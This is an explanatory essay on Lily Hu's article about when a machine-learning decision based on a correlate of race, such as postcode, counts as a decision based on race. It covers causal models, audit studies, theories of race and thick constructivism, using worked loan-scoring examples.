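# Lily Hu's "What is 'Race' in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?"

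## When is a decision based on a correlate of race a decision based on race?

*What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?* is a 2024 article by the philosopher Lily Hu about discrimination by machine learning systems, which find patterns in past records and use them to score new cases. These systems usually have no record of anyone's race, but they use features correlated with race, such as where people live. Hu asks when a decision based on such a feature is a decision based on race. Lawyers and statisticians have their own approaches to that question, and Hu's answer depends on a theory of what race is.

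Hu is an assistant professor of philosophy at Yale who works on how social scientists infer causes (Phenomenal World, *Lily Hu*). Her doctoral study at Harvard was in applied mathematics and philosophy (LPE Project, *Lily Hu*). She presented the argument on 20 July 2022 at UCLA's Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics, in a talk with the same title and nearly the same abstract as the article. The *Journal of Moral Philosophy* published the article in volume 21, issue 1–2, pages 1–26. The article is dated 2023 in some citations and on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, and 2024, the year of the volume, in other citations.

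### The postcode case

Suppose a bank trains a model to predict which applicants will repay a loan, after removing race and names from the training data. Postcode still predicts repayment in that data, so the model lowers the scores of applicants from certain postcodes. Because housing segregation ties postcode to race, the model rejects Black applicants at a higher rate than white ones, perhaps at close to the rate it would have if the data included race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* introduces the problem with this case. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* (2025), calls a version of it "Unintentional Redlining", after the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

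Suppose a model scores 1,000 applicants from each of two postcodes. Northside has 800 Black applicants and 200 white ones, and Southside has 200 Black and 800 white. The model takes 50 points off every Northside applicant and none off the others. Black applicants lose 40 points on average and white applicants lose 10. But white applicants from Northside lose 50 points, Black applicants from Southside lose none, and neighbours of different races with the same finances get the same score. The case is hard because the gap in averages is a reason to suspect that the model marks down Black applicants indirectly, while the neighbours' equal scores are a reason to think it acts only on address.

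Deleting the race column does not settle who is right. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, describes this common practice, known as "fairness through blindness", and explains that the remaining columns often hold enough racial information for a model to reconstruct race. If the bank also deletes postcode, the retrained model will probably put weight on another feature that correlates with postcode.

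The opposite policy, counting every correlated feature as race, seems too broad, because it would leave a bank with almost no way to assess loan applicants. Income and wealth correlate with race, since the average Black American has less of both than the average white American, but they are also plainly relevant to whether someone can repay a loan. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* points out that online purchases and location data may correlate with race more closely than postcode does.

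### Proxies and the law

In this debate, a proxy is a feature that correlates with race and can stand in for it in a prediction. Many features correlate with race, so writers have looked for a further condition that a feature must meet before it should be treated like race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out four accounts of that condition.

On the simplest account, the answer depends on how strong the correlation is. Consider an employer's model that gives lower scores to graduates of women's colleges. Nearly everyone with such a degree is a woman, but most women don't have one, so the account also needs a rule for which of these proportions matters.

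The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz look instead at why the feature is predictive. Suppose an insurer may not use genetic information, and its model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts insurance claims only because it correlates with the genes, which makes it a proxy for them. Hellman observes that postcode fails this test because it also correlates with wealth and income and would still predict repayment among people of a single race.

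A historical account implies the opposite in both cases. On this account, postcode is a proxy for race because past housing discrimination helps explain why the two correlate, but membership in the support group is not, because no comparable injustice explains who joins.

In US constitutional law, the answer depends on intention. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a hiring preference for veterans was not sex discrimination, even though 97.7 per cent of veterans were men, because nothing showed that the legislature had adopted it to exclude women. By that test, a bank that merely let the training procedure find the postcodes has not used them as a proxy for race.

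Each of these accounts assumes that postcode and race are distinct, then tries to identify the link between them that matters. Hellman notes that a feature may instead be part of what the protected trait is. In that case, the feature is not a proxy, and anyone who acts on it acts on the trait itself.

Whether a decision counts as based on race affects how US law treats it. *Disparate treatment* is treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race, as when a loan officer charges Black borrowers a higher rate. *Disparate impact* occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more and lacks adequate justification. An example is a minimum loan size that shuts out most buyers in Black neighbourhoods and that the bank cannot defend on grounds of cost. A lender has a much harder time justifying disparate treatment by race than a neutral rule with unequal effects, so the bank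 in the postcode case has a strong reason to call postcode neutral.

Whether a decision counts as based on race matters more in 2026 than it did a few years ago. In August the Federal Trade Commission joined other federal agencies in ending enforcement of disparate impact claims (Berry 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). In October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau for eliminating or narrowing three protections in Regulation B, which implements the federal statute on equal access to credit. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer 2026). With fewer agencies willing to pursue disparate impact, an applicant whom the postcode model turns down has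 more reason to argue that the bank treated her worse because of race.

Hellman credits Hu with separating two readings of "because" here. On the reasons reading, people discriminate by race when they take themselves to be acting on race as a consideration. On the causes reading, it is enough that race caused them to act as they did. An employer who sincerely disregards race, but unconsciously reads a Black applicant's CV less generously, discriminates only on the causes reading. That reading is the obvious one for algorithms, since software has no considerations of its own. It is also the usual one among quantitative researchers, who commonly equate disparate treatment with the causal effect of perceived race, according to *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann 2024).

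### Causal models

Researchers who take the causal reading usually work with a structural causal model, a set of variables and functions that states how each variable responds when others change. For the bank it might look like this, with postcode equal to 1 for Northside and 0 for Southside, and income in thousands of dollars:

- postcode = *f*(race, other factors)
- income = *g*(race, other factors)
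- score = 600 − 50 × postcode + 2 × income

Race appears in the equation for income because, as Hellman notes, it may affect earnings directly, through employer discrimination, or indirectly, through worse schooling. An *intervention* sets one variable to a chosen value, cuts it off from its usual causes, and leaves the other equations unchanged. If we intervene to put an applicant in Northside, the score drops by 50 points, whatever normally leads people to live there.

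Now suppose that an intervention on one applicant's race would change her postcode from Southside to Northside and her income from $50,000 to $40,000, lowering her score from 700 to 630. The *direct effect* of race is the change in score that would remain if every intermediate variable kept its old value. Here it is zero, because race does not appear in the equation for the score. All 70 points are an *indirect effect* through postcode and income. A *path-specific effect* is the part that occurs along particular causal paths, which here is 50 points through postcode and 20 through income.

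A causal theorist can use these distinctions to sort the correlates of race. If only direct effects count as discrimination, the bank did not discriminate. If the path through a segregated housing market is unfair and the path through income is fair, the bank is responsible for the 50 points that come through housing but not the 20 that come through income. Designers of fair algorithms have pursued this idea by correcting the variables that lie on unfair paths. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) discusses this approach as the "path-specific effects" view.

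To look for effects of race, experimenters use *audit studies*, in which they send decision-makers matched cases that differ only in a signal of race. They might send the same CV under a name common among Black Americans and under one common among white Americans. This comparison is an *all-else-equal contrast*, which changes race, or a signal of it, and holds every other feature fixed. Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, notes that the literature defends this design on the grounds that credible inference requires it. An audit of the postcode model would find no effect of race, because any two files with the same postcode and income get the same score.

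Causal models of this sort need *modularity*, which means that an analyst must be able to change each variable without changing the others, except through its effects. Postcode and income meet this requirement, since a person can move house on the same salary. Total debt and credit card debt do not, because card debt is part of total debt. If a borrower's card balance rises by $1,000 and her other loans stay the same, her total debt rises by $1,000 by definition, rather than as a causal effect like the borrowing that might follow the loss of a job.

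Philosophers call this a *constitutive relation*, meaning that one thing is part of what another thing is, rather than its cause or effect. Being crimson, for example, is a way of being red rather than a cause of it, so it would be odd to ask how much of an object's redness was a direct effect of its being crimson. Modularity requires that race can be a separate variable, like the one in the bank's equations. Hu denies that it can, and whether she is right depends on what race is.

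### Theories of race

The oldest theory, racial naturalism, holds that the members of each race share an inherited biological essence that explains their character and behaviour. Philosophers and scientists now reject it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race*. Some philosophers still defend a more modest biological realism. Quayshawn Spencer, for example, argues that five human populations known to geneticists match the racial categories of the US government. Critics reply that the number of groups depends on the researcher, because the software returns however many genetic clusters it is set to find. On any biological view, an address is not part of anyone's race, so the bank's postcodes can only be correlates of it.

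Sceptics such as Naomi Zack, and Anthony Appiah in his earlier work, start from the failure of naturalism. They argue that "race" could only refer to discrete biological groups, and that since there are none, there are no races. A sceptic can still object to what the bank does, but not on the ground that it acted on anyone's actual race. Singh and Wodak (2024) take this further in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?* If a landlord turns away a white tenant in the mistaken belief that the tenant is Black, the tenant's actual race cannot explain the refusal. They argue that discrimination needs the same kind of explanation when the landlord is right about the tenant's race, and hence that the existence of racial discrimination is no evidence that races exist.

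Constructivists accept the sceptics' claims about biology but hold that human practices have made races real. According to *thin constructivism*, social practice gives races their significance, but a person's race depends only on appearance and ancestry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classifies Charles Mills, Lucius Outlaw and Robert Gooding-Williams as thin constructivists. For a thin constructivist, segregation may be one of the most important facts about race in America, but where a person lives is not part of that person's race, so a postcode is a correlate or an effect of race.

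Other constructivists give social facts a larger role in defining race. Michael Root points out that someone who counts as Black in the United States might well not count as Black in Brazil, because the two countries have different institutions for dividing people up. Sally Haslanger makes hierarchy part of the definition. On her account, the members of a race are people whom others observe or imagine to have bodily features that point to ancestors from a certain region. Others take those features to mark them for a subordinate or privileged position, and this marking helps to keep them in it. Chike Jeffers replies that shared culture also makes races what they are, and that races could outlast the hierarchy that produced them. If social facts of either sort make up a person's race, some of what the bank's model picks up could be race itself.

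Hu defends a view of this kind, *thick constructivism*. On this view, to have a race is to occupy a social position that society assigns people on the basis of certain bodily traits and that is marked by a set of statistical regularities. Hu argues that acting on the correlations that make up that position is itself acting on the basis of race.

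## Why does Hu reject answers that sort the causal effects of race?

Causal approaches to discrimination model race as influencing a decision along several routes, and differ over which of those effects count as discriminatory. Hu objects that they share a "metaphysical timidity". People who use them sort the effects of race without first saying what race is, so they have no grounds for deciding where race stops and its effects begin.

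### Three ways of sorting

The strictest approach counts only direct effects. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal models, illustrates it with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, a case that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, take apart. The university admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female ones. Within departments the gap vanished, because women applied more often to departments with few places per applicant. Pearl draws one arrow from sex straight to admission and a second route through choice of department, and treats the direct effect as intentional discrimination. For a department *d* it is

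E[admission | do(sex = male, department = *d*)] − E[admission | do(sex = female, department = *d*)]

where E is an average and "do" marks an intervention. If applicants to the same department were otherwise alike, this comes to roughly zero at Berkeley.

A second approach adds the path-specific effects that run along unfair routes. The third, counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017, rules out any effect of race at all. A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair to a person of race *a* with recorded features *x* if, for every outcome *y* and every other race *a′*,

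P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = *y* | X = *x*, A = *a*) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = *y* | X = *x*, A = *a*)

Here A is race, X is the recorded features, and U is the background factors that the model leaves unexplained. To check the condition, an analyst estimates U from the person's record, switches race from *a* to *a′* in the model, updates every variable that race affects, and recomputes the prediction. The probability of a given prediction must be the same under *a* and *a′*.

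The bank's postcode model shows no direct effect of race, but it fails counterfactual fairness, which rules out all effects of race, even those that run through income.

Defenders of path-specific methods accept that these methods need moral judgements about which causal paths are fair. Hu argues in Phenomenal World that such judgements don't come in a form that a model can use. She imagines Jamal, a Black student with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school, and asks who his white counterpart would be. He could be a Greg at the same school with the same 3.7, or with 3.9 to allow for the gap between Black and white students there. He could also be a Greg with 3.82 at the mostly white school nearby, adjusted by the national gap. Both gaps are equally solid facts. Hu argues that people choose between these Gregs by asking what would be fair to Jamal, and then adjust the model to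 fit the answer.

### Direct effects under magnification

Hu argues in *Direct Effects* (Phenomenal World, 2020) that the direct effect depends on such choices too. Suppose race makes a $10,000 difference to wages, $6,000 of it because Black and white workers end up in different segments of the labour market. One researcher draws a single arrow from race to wages and reports a direct effect of $10,000. Another draws labour-market position as a separate variable and reports $4,000. They agree on every causal fact, but the first has left the labour market in the background, much as someone who says a match caused a fire leaves out the oxygen.

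Adding variables can shrink an estimate, which Hu grants is a banal statistical point. She is interested in the second researcher's claim about the world, that a person's place in a segregated labour market is distinct from their race. An analyst who keeps adding variables of this kind can make the direct effect of race disappear, and with it the complaint of discrimination.

One way to stop the slide is to define the direct effect positively, as the effect of racial animus. But no experiment isolates animus. If employers call Gregs back more often than Jamals, the result, strictly speaking, shows only a reaction to names. Nobody would infer hostility to Claires from a study in which Katies did better. Researchers infer hostility to Black people from the Greg and Jamal result because they already know something about race in America.

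So far the argument shows only that what counts as a "direct effect" depends on the model. Someone might still have a good reason to prefer a model with a particular level of detail. The modularity argument is meant to show that no level is adequate.

### The modularity argument

Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology at Yale, made the original case. The usual objection to treating race as a cause is that nobody can change a person's race at the moment of a police stop. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, sets that objection aside, since there are workarounds. In a 1984 comedy sketch, for instance, Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up to find out how New York treats a white man. The trouble is that an experiment of this sort isolates race only if race is no more than its outward signs, such as skin colour, and a constructivist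 denies that. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann then restated the problem in terms of modularity. Their reasoning, applied to race, runs roughly as follows:

1. To sort the effects of race, a researcher puts race into a causal model alongside features such as schooling, address and income.
2. The model yields meaningful direct and path-specific effects only if it is modular, so that changing one variable is not itself a change to another.
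3. Race is a social status, and patterns in schooling, address and income are part of what that status is.
4. Changing part of what something is changes the thing itself.
5. So a model that contains both race and these features is not modular.
6. So the quantities it yields are not effects of race as race exists in our society.

The argument depends most on premise 3, which a thin constructivist will reject. Premise 4 also faces an objection, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate with religion. Sunday Mass is plausibly part of what Catholicism is, yet plenty of Catholics never go, so it seems easy to change one without changing the other. They answer that the constitutive relation holds at the level of society. If every Catholic gave up Mass and went to synagogue on Saturdays, a modular model would imply that being Catholic remained exactly what it is now and kept all its other effects,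 which is absurd. Similarly, they argue, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means socially, so Pearl's diagram of Berkeley cannot treat choice of department as a separate effect of sex.

This answer is strong against claims about whole societies. Some researchers estimate how many police killings of Black people would remain if Black and white Americans had the same incomes. Hu asks why anyone should expect race to work as it does now in a country so different from this one. The answer is weaker against questions about one person. If one Black applicant moves from Northside to Southside, the city stays as segregated as before, and segregation still contributes whatever it did to the meaning of race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that researchers care about individual cases only for what they reveal about general relations. That is true of much social science, but a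 rejected applicant may care only about her own case.

The two earlier papers are mainly about what causal models get wrong. Hu's article applies the same idea to correlates of race, where machine learning makes the question hard to avoid. It also supplies the theory of race that premise 3 depends on. If some correlations are part of race, then asking which causal route connects them to race is the wrong way to tell whether a decision based on them is based on race.

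### The résumé study

The standard test case is a 2004 audit study by the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who answered job advertisements with fictitious résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. To choose the names, they combined birth records with a survey of how people perceived each name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately Black names, because respondents did not perceive them as Black.

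On the usual reading, the gap is the direct effect of race because the résumés were identical except for race. That inference works only if race and qualifications are separate variables. In Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019), Hu considers what follows if they are not. Part of being Black in the American labour market may be having less access to good schools and jobs, and less chance of turning ability into an impressive résumé. If so, a Jamal and a Greg with the same résumé still differ in social position, and "identical except for race" no longer describes them.

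Hu takes the callback gap as evidence of discrimination, but her reason is moral. She thinks employers ought to treat people with the same résumé alike. The study's design already reflects that judgement, since the economists matched the résumés on work history but not on favourite colour. On any theory of race, random assignment shows that the names changed the callback rate. The dispute is over whether that change should be called the effect of race, and whether discrimination is nothing more than an effect of this kind.

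### Perceived race

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that experimenters should speak of perceived race instead. An employer can form a belief about an applicant's race in a moment, and a name on a page can change that belief. With D for the race that the decision-maker perceives, X for the other features and Y for the outcome, the average effect is

E[Y(D = Black, X = *x*) − Y(D = white, X = *x*)]

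In their 2024 article in *Law & Society Review*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask what a perception of race contains. They discuss a study by Johann Gaebler and colleagues, who found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when the charges, prior arrests and other recorded details were the same. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect. But a prosecutor who knows how heavily the police target Black people may find an empty record surprisingly clean for a Black arrestee and merely normal for a white one. Likewise, an arrest in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, is unremarkable for a Black arrestee and odd for a white one. Matching the recorded details therefore makes the two cases differ in how unusual those details are for each arrestee. Whether equal charging rates are fair then depends on how a prosecutor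 ought to read the two records.

This answer rests on a psychological claim that researchers can test, and some already have. In work that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite, people were more likely to see a push as violent when they took the person pushing to be Black, and distinctively Black names prompted beliefs about class and criminal records. These results make it hard to maintain that perceiving race is only perceiving skin colour. As Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say, they do not make experiments on racial cues pointless. The proposal is more plainly limited when applied to algorithms, because the bank's model does not perceive anyone's race and so there is no perception to vary.

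### Signals

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends audit studies without reducing race to how people perceive it. He distinguishes a category C, such as race, a signal S that reliably tracks it, such as a name, and an outcome Y. An ordinary intervention on a name would cut its connection with race, so an employer could no longer infer race from it. The experimenter instead sets S to the value it would have had if C had been different. Similarly, nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but an art dealer can label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. A lower offer shows that authenticity affects the price, even though the dealer changed only the label and the value people place on authenticity is a social construct.

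This is a good answer to the charge that audit studies presuppose a biological view of race, because race can be a social status and still be distinct from the names that signal it. But the account has the awkward consequence, which Weinberger acknowledges, of suggesting that an employer who rejects a white applicant they mistakenly believe is Black has not discriminated by race. Singh and Wodak, by contrast, hold that mistaken and accurate cases need the same explanation.

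The method works when one signal can be changed without changing the others. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man playing Hillary Clinton and a woman playing Donald Trump, using the same words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. A smile means something different on a man, so a fair test might have to change the smiling too, and then perhaps the jokes and the tone of voice. Weinberger concedes that if the list of changes has no end, the causal question no longer has a clear meaning. He also concedes that ignoring the effect of race through qualifications in a hiring study requires a moral assumption about what employers may consider.

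Those concessions bring Weinberger closer to Hu than his criticism of Kohler-Hausmann suggests. He also sets aside redlining and other uses of indirect proxies as a harder problem, so he doesn't resolve the postcode case. His best argument against abandoning causal tests is practical. An employer may lawfully reject someone out of personal dislike, so the law needs a way to distinguish that from rejection because of race. If changing someone's race meant changing everything about the person, the law couldn't tell the two apart. Anyone who gives up causal tests needs another way to distinguish them.

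### Two models and an alignment

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues dispute the first premise in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They accept that social features help constitute categories such as gender, but deny that a researcher must put a category and its constituents in the same model. An accountant who reports card debt and total debt separately has no modularity problem, and they propose a similar separation for gender and race.

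Their introductory example is a bird trained to peck at anything red. A low-level model has a variable for the exact shade, such as crimson, scarlet, cyan or turquoise, and a high-level model has a variable for the colour, red or blue. In both models, the variable affects whether the bird pecks. An *alignment*, written τ, is a function that translates values in the low-level model into values in the high-level one. Here it maps crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

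Almost any two models can have an alignment, so the important condition is *causal consistency*. Start with a crimson object and change it to cyan. The bird stops pecking, and the analyst translates that result into high-level terms. Now take the other route. Translate the intervention first, so that it becomes a change from red to blue, and carry it out in the high-level model. The bird stops pecking again. The alignment is causally consistent if both routes lead to the same result for every intervention I:

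τ(P<sub>low</sub><sup>I</sup>) = P<sub>high</sub><sup>τ(I)</sup>

where P is the probability distribution that follows the intervention. A bird that pecked at scarlet but ignored crimson would break the condition, because "make it red" would have no single result.

For gender, the low-level model might include name, pronouns, dress and college, and the alignment would state which combinations of these features amount to being a woman. Gender causes worse treatment if changing a person's gender, by changing those features, changes the outcome. The constitutive relation remains, but it holds between the two models, so step 5 of the modularity argument is no longer an obstacle. The charge of timidity hardly applies to an analyst who works this way either, since she has to write down what the category consists of before she measures anything.

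Two choices remain that mathematics can't settle. The first is the alignment. Hu and her opponents dispute whether an address helps to constitute race, and the framework is compatible with either answer. The second is which low-level change to make. Many combinations of features correspond to the same race, so an experimenter could "change race" by altering a name alone, or a name, a school and an address together, and might find a different gap each time. Leavitt calls such quantities a family of race effects. Mossé and colleagues leave open which of these changes matters morally, and argue that the need to choose is no objection to causal models as such. They seem right, but the need to choose is also most of what Hu wanted to establish about sorting.

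The bank's model raises a further difficulty. Suppose the alignment makes race depend on appearance, ancestry and postcode together, so that an applicant from either district can count as Black. Setting an applicant's race to Black then lowers her score by 50 points if the low-level change puts her in Northside, but has no effect if it puts her in Southside. Like the bird that ignores crimson, the model has no single response to the high-level category, so exact consistency fails. Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, but the approximation here would have to be loose. A critic may also doubt that any alignment exists. Mossé and colleagues note that someone might hold that race, class and gender all help to constitute one another. If so, there may be no lower level from which to build them.

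### Moral premises in causal questions

Hu has since taken the point about choice further in *Sex Discrimination, Normativity, and Begging the Causal Question* (2025; abstract on PhilPeople). She considers the view that an action discriminates by sex if sex causes the bad outcome in the right way. She argues that attempts to settle whether it did end up assuming the answer. A case that Weinberger takes from Kohler-Hausmann and two co-authors shows how this can happen. An employer fires a man for being married to a man, the kind of dispute behind the Supreme Court's decision in *Bostock*. Sex made the difference if we compare him with a woman married to a man, but not if we compare him with a woman married to a woman. To choose the comparison, we must already have a view on whether sexual orientation belongs to the social category of sex.

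In *Normative Facts and Causal Structure*, forthcoming in the *Journal of Philosophy*, Hu uses a puzzle about how audit studies work to argue that, for categories such as race and sex, what causes what depends partly on moral and political facts. The argument challenges a reply open to defenders of causal accounts, that once somebody has chosen the comparison, the rest is a matter of fact. This claim is much more ambitious than the modularity argument, and the case against sorting does not need it. That case requires only that a researcher who reports "the effect of race" has already decided what belongs to race and which people to compare.

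## How does thick constructivism decide whether an algorithm acts on race?

Hu treats a race as a social position and decides what belongs to race on that basis. If the link between race and postcode is part of that position, the bank's model acts on race itself, however the two are causally connected.

### The argument

In outline, Hu reasons as follows:

1. Races are social positions. To have a race is to stand in a particular set of social relations.
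2. Certain statistical regularities define each position.
3. Society places people in these positions on the basis of bodily traits and supposed ancestry.
4. So the regularities in step 2 are part of what a race is, rather than effects or signs of it.
5. To act on part of what a race is is to act on race.
6. So an algorithm that acts on those regularities acts on race.

Being a tenant is a social position too. A person is a tenant because she owes someone rent for the use of a home, not because of anything about her body or character. But a race has no equivalent of a lease that sets out its terms, so anyone who wants to know them has to look at how people's lives actually go, which statistics can describe.

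In the example city, most Black applicants live in Northside and most white applicants live in Southside. A thin constructivist treats this as a fact about Black people, probably one with an ugly history. But Hu holds, in a passage that Hellman quotes, that certain correlations of this kind "disclose social facts that define the category 'Black'". The pattern doesn't have to hold for every person. A Black applicant who lives in Southside still occupies a position from which most people end up in Northside, just as a house on a flood plain is at risk even if it has never flooded.

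Step 3 distinguishes race from poverty or bad housing. A poor white family may pay the same rent to the same landlord as a poor Black family, but society did not put the white family in that position because of its looks or descent. Leavitt quotes Hu as saying that society places people in this way based on "phenotype and supposed ancestry". The ancestry that matters is the one other people attribute to someone, whether or not they are right.

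Step 5 is plausible if it means only that the postcode model penalises people for one element of a racial position. Similarly, a bank that turns away anyone with a large card balance penalises people for one kind of debt. Card debt is part of total debt, but it would be misleading to say that the bank acts on total debt, because it may still accept someone who owes far more on a car.

### Taylor's account

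The philosopher Paul Taylor defends a similar definition. As Mossé and colleagues summarise it, Taylor takes a person's race to consist of appearance, ancestry, and a position in the social conditions that correlate statistically with those two, including employment, insurance and housing. In Hu's account, too, appearance and ancestry determine which position a person gets, and statistical regularities describe what the position is like. Hu applies this account to machine learning, which is very good at finding such regularities.

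Thin constructivists accept the same statistics but deny that the statistics describe what race is. Mossé and colleagues think thin constructivists therefore struggle to explain how people can pass as members of another race, or change race when they move somewhere with different categories. The objection has some force, but a thin constructivist can answer that each country has its own rule, based on appearance and ancestry, for who counts as Black, and that someone who passes misleads others about their race without changing it.

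In the talk abstract *Racial difference and difference-making*, Hu (2026) says most scholars today think social differences both define race and result from it. The agreement may be narrower, since thin constructivists accept only that race explains such differences.

Not all thick constructivists give housing a role in making up race. Mossé and colleagues count Charles Mills as a thick constructivist, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes him as a thin one. Mills lists seven criteria for racial identity: bodily appearance, ancestry, a person's own awareness of that ancestry, public awareness of it, culture, experience and self-identification. Address is not among them, although living in Northside would no doubt shape someone's experience. A philosopher could therefore agree that social facts help to make up race and still deny that postcode is one of those facts.

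### Postcodes and milk

Suppose the bank also buys data on grocery shopping, and the model learns to take points off people who buy lactose-free milk. The ability to digest lactose varies with ancestry, so let Black applicants make up 80 per cent of the buyers, the same as their share of Northside. Milk and postcode now have the same correlation with race. But while a choice of milk seems implausible as part of a racial position, residence in a segregated city is a good candidate, because it helps to determine which schools children attend and how the police treat their parents.

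No calculation on these correlations could distinguish the two features. Under Hu's definition, the difference is whether the correlations constitute race as a social position. But the definition doesn't provide a procedure for deciding that, so classifying a new feature requires a further test.

One candidate test, drawn from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument about Catholics and Mass, is whether race would still be what it is now if a trait's correlation with race vanished across the whole society. Race would stay the same if a pill cured lactose intolerance, but being Black would be noticeably different if Black and white people came to live in the same neighbourhoods. The test works well for these two cases but is less reliable when a social position consists of many regularities. Racial hierarchy could survive the end of segregated housing through jobs and policing, or the end of unequal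 jobs through housing, so each regularity may look dispensable when considered alone.

The results also depend on what the person applying the test already thinks about race. Someone who agrees with Chike Jeffers that races could outlast hierarchy may say that race would remain in a fully integrated city, and conclude that segregation was never part of what race is.

A better test may be to ask what keeps the correlation in place. If people maintain it by sorting one another according to looks and descent, it belongs to the racial position. By this test, segregation is part of that position and milk is not. The test resembles the philosopher Gabrielle Johnson's view. Hellman reports that Johnson counts a feature as a proxy when a chain of explanation leads back from its use to acts of discrimination. Johnson does not require the feature to correlate with race now, whereas a thick constructivist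 needs a position that people currently occupy. The test reintroduces causal explanation, but that need not trouble Hu, because she objects to sorting the effects of race without a theory of race, and the test presupposes such a theory.

Mossé and colleagues doubt that a purely metaphysical boundary separates race from its social surroundings. They think that deciding which features count as part of race is partly a moral question, and partly an empirical one because a grouping of features is useful only if it helps to explain how people are treated. Hu promises an answer "in a principled manner", and if Mossé and colleagues are right, some of the principles must be moral. Hu's later claim that causal facts about race depend on moral ones suggests that she would accept this.

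The milk case also shows that thick constructivism cannot replace a theory of proxies. If milk purchases predict repayment only because they correlate with race, they are a proxy for race by Prince and Schwarcz's test, while postcode is not. Thick constructivism gives the opposite result in both cases. But a model that lowers Black applicants' scores because of what they buy is surely open to objection, so a thick constructivist should keep a separate category for features that stand in for race without being part of it.

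### Income and justification

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* lists postcode, income and past arrests among the features that critics commonly call proxies for race. All three look like elements of a racial position in the United States. Taylor's list includes employment, which makes it difficult to exclude income. If income is included, a bank that checks whether applicants can afford their repayments acts on race, and so does almost every other lender.

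Hu's definition refers only to "a certain set" of regularities, so a defender could try to leave income out. That seems unpromising, since the income gap is at least as central to racial inequality in America as residential patterns are. It would be better to accept the result and deny that acting on race is always wrong. Hellman draws a similar distinction using a law that sets a minimum driving age of sixteen. The law discriminates by age in a descriptive sense, because it treats younger people worse, but it is plainly permissible. Hellman holds that such treatment on the basis of race needs a weighty justification, which is sometimes available.

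The bank could defend counting income, since people who cannot afford a loan may be worse off for getting it. The postcode deduction is harder to defend. The model already counts income, so a Northside applicant loses 50 points even when they earn exactly as much as someone in Southside. The bank would have to show that the address indicates some further risk, and that it is fair to count that risk against the applicant.

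If this reply is right, a great many ordinary decisions are made "on the basis of race", including some meant to help, and we have to ask which of them are justified. Hellman discusses a university that favours applicants whose parents did not finish college. If parents' education is part of a racial position, this preference is as much based on race as the bank's deduction is. A thick constructivist who approves of the university's preference but condemns the bank's deduction must therefore explain what makes a race-based decision wrong, which the theory of race does not settle.

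Hellman prefers to ask which features we ought to treat as if they were the protected trait. An employer who refuses to hire wheelchair users should have to meet the same standard whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or an aspect of it. This makes it less urgent to settle what the trait consists of, but Hellman concedes that a thick constructivist will count some features as race that do not qualify as proxies in this sense. Hellman thinks traits such as race are protected because treating people differently because of them is especially likely to demean them, so using a proxy must send a similar message. A penalty for living in a neighbourhood that everyone thinks of as Black might well send that message. A lender's use of income probably does not, and neither does a secret penalty for buying milk.

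### Moving house

Mossé and colleagues argue that a feature such as postcode can help to constitute race even though changing it alone leaves a person's race as it was, because so much else stays the same. A Black applicant therefore doesn't become less Black by moving to Southside. They cite the legal scholar Ian Haney-López, who defines a person's race by "chance, context, and choice". Chance covers looks and ancestry, context is the surrounding society, and choice is the decisions of daily life. People control only their choices, and context limits what those choices can achieve. A Black family's move to a mostly white neighbourhood also has a racial meaning that a white family's move there lacks, even though nobody's race changes.

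This deals with a change of address, but it is less clear what to say about someone who also changes job, school and friends. Leavitt's reading of thick constructivism avoids the difficulty, because it holds that actual or presumed descent determines who belongs to a race and that membership makes the other attributes more likely. Leavitt adapts an image of race as a bundle of sticks, in which the attributes are the sticks and membership is the string that ties them together. Hereditary titles work in much the same way. A man becomes a duke by descent, but being a duke is a matter of rank, and he keeps that rank if he sells the family estate.

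Leavitt's version fits step 3 and seems the best answer to the objection. It also brings thick constructivism closer to thin constructivism, since the two views now largely agree about who belongs to which race and differ over what it means to belong to one. But it makes the argument depend more on step 5, because the bank acts on something typical of a racial position that people outside that position can also have.

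### The white applicant from Northside

Two hundred of the applicants who lose 50 points are white. If the deduction is based on race, the bank may seem to have racially discriminated against them too, which is odd, because society did not put them in Northside for being Black. But it would be just as odd to say that the deduction is based on race for a Black applicant and not for a white neighbour, when the same line of code makes both deductions.

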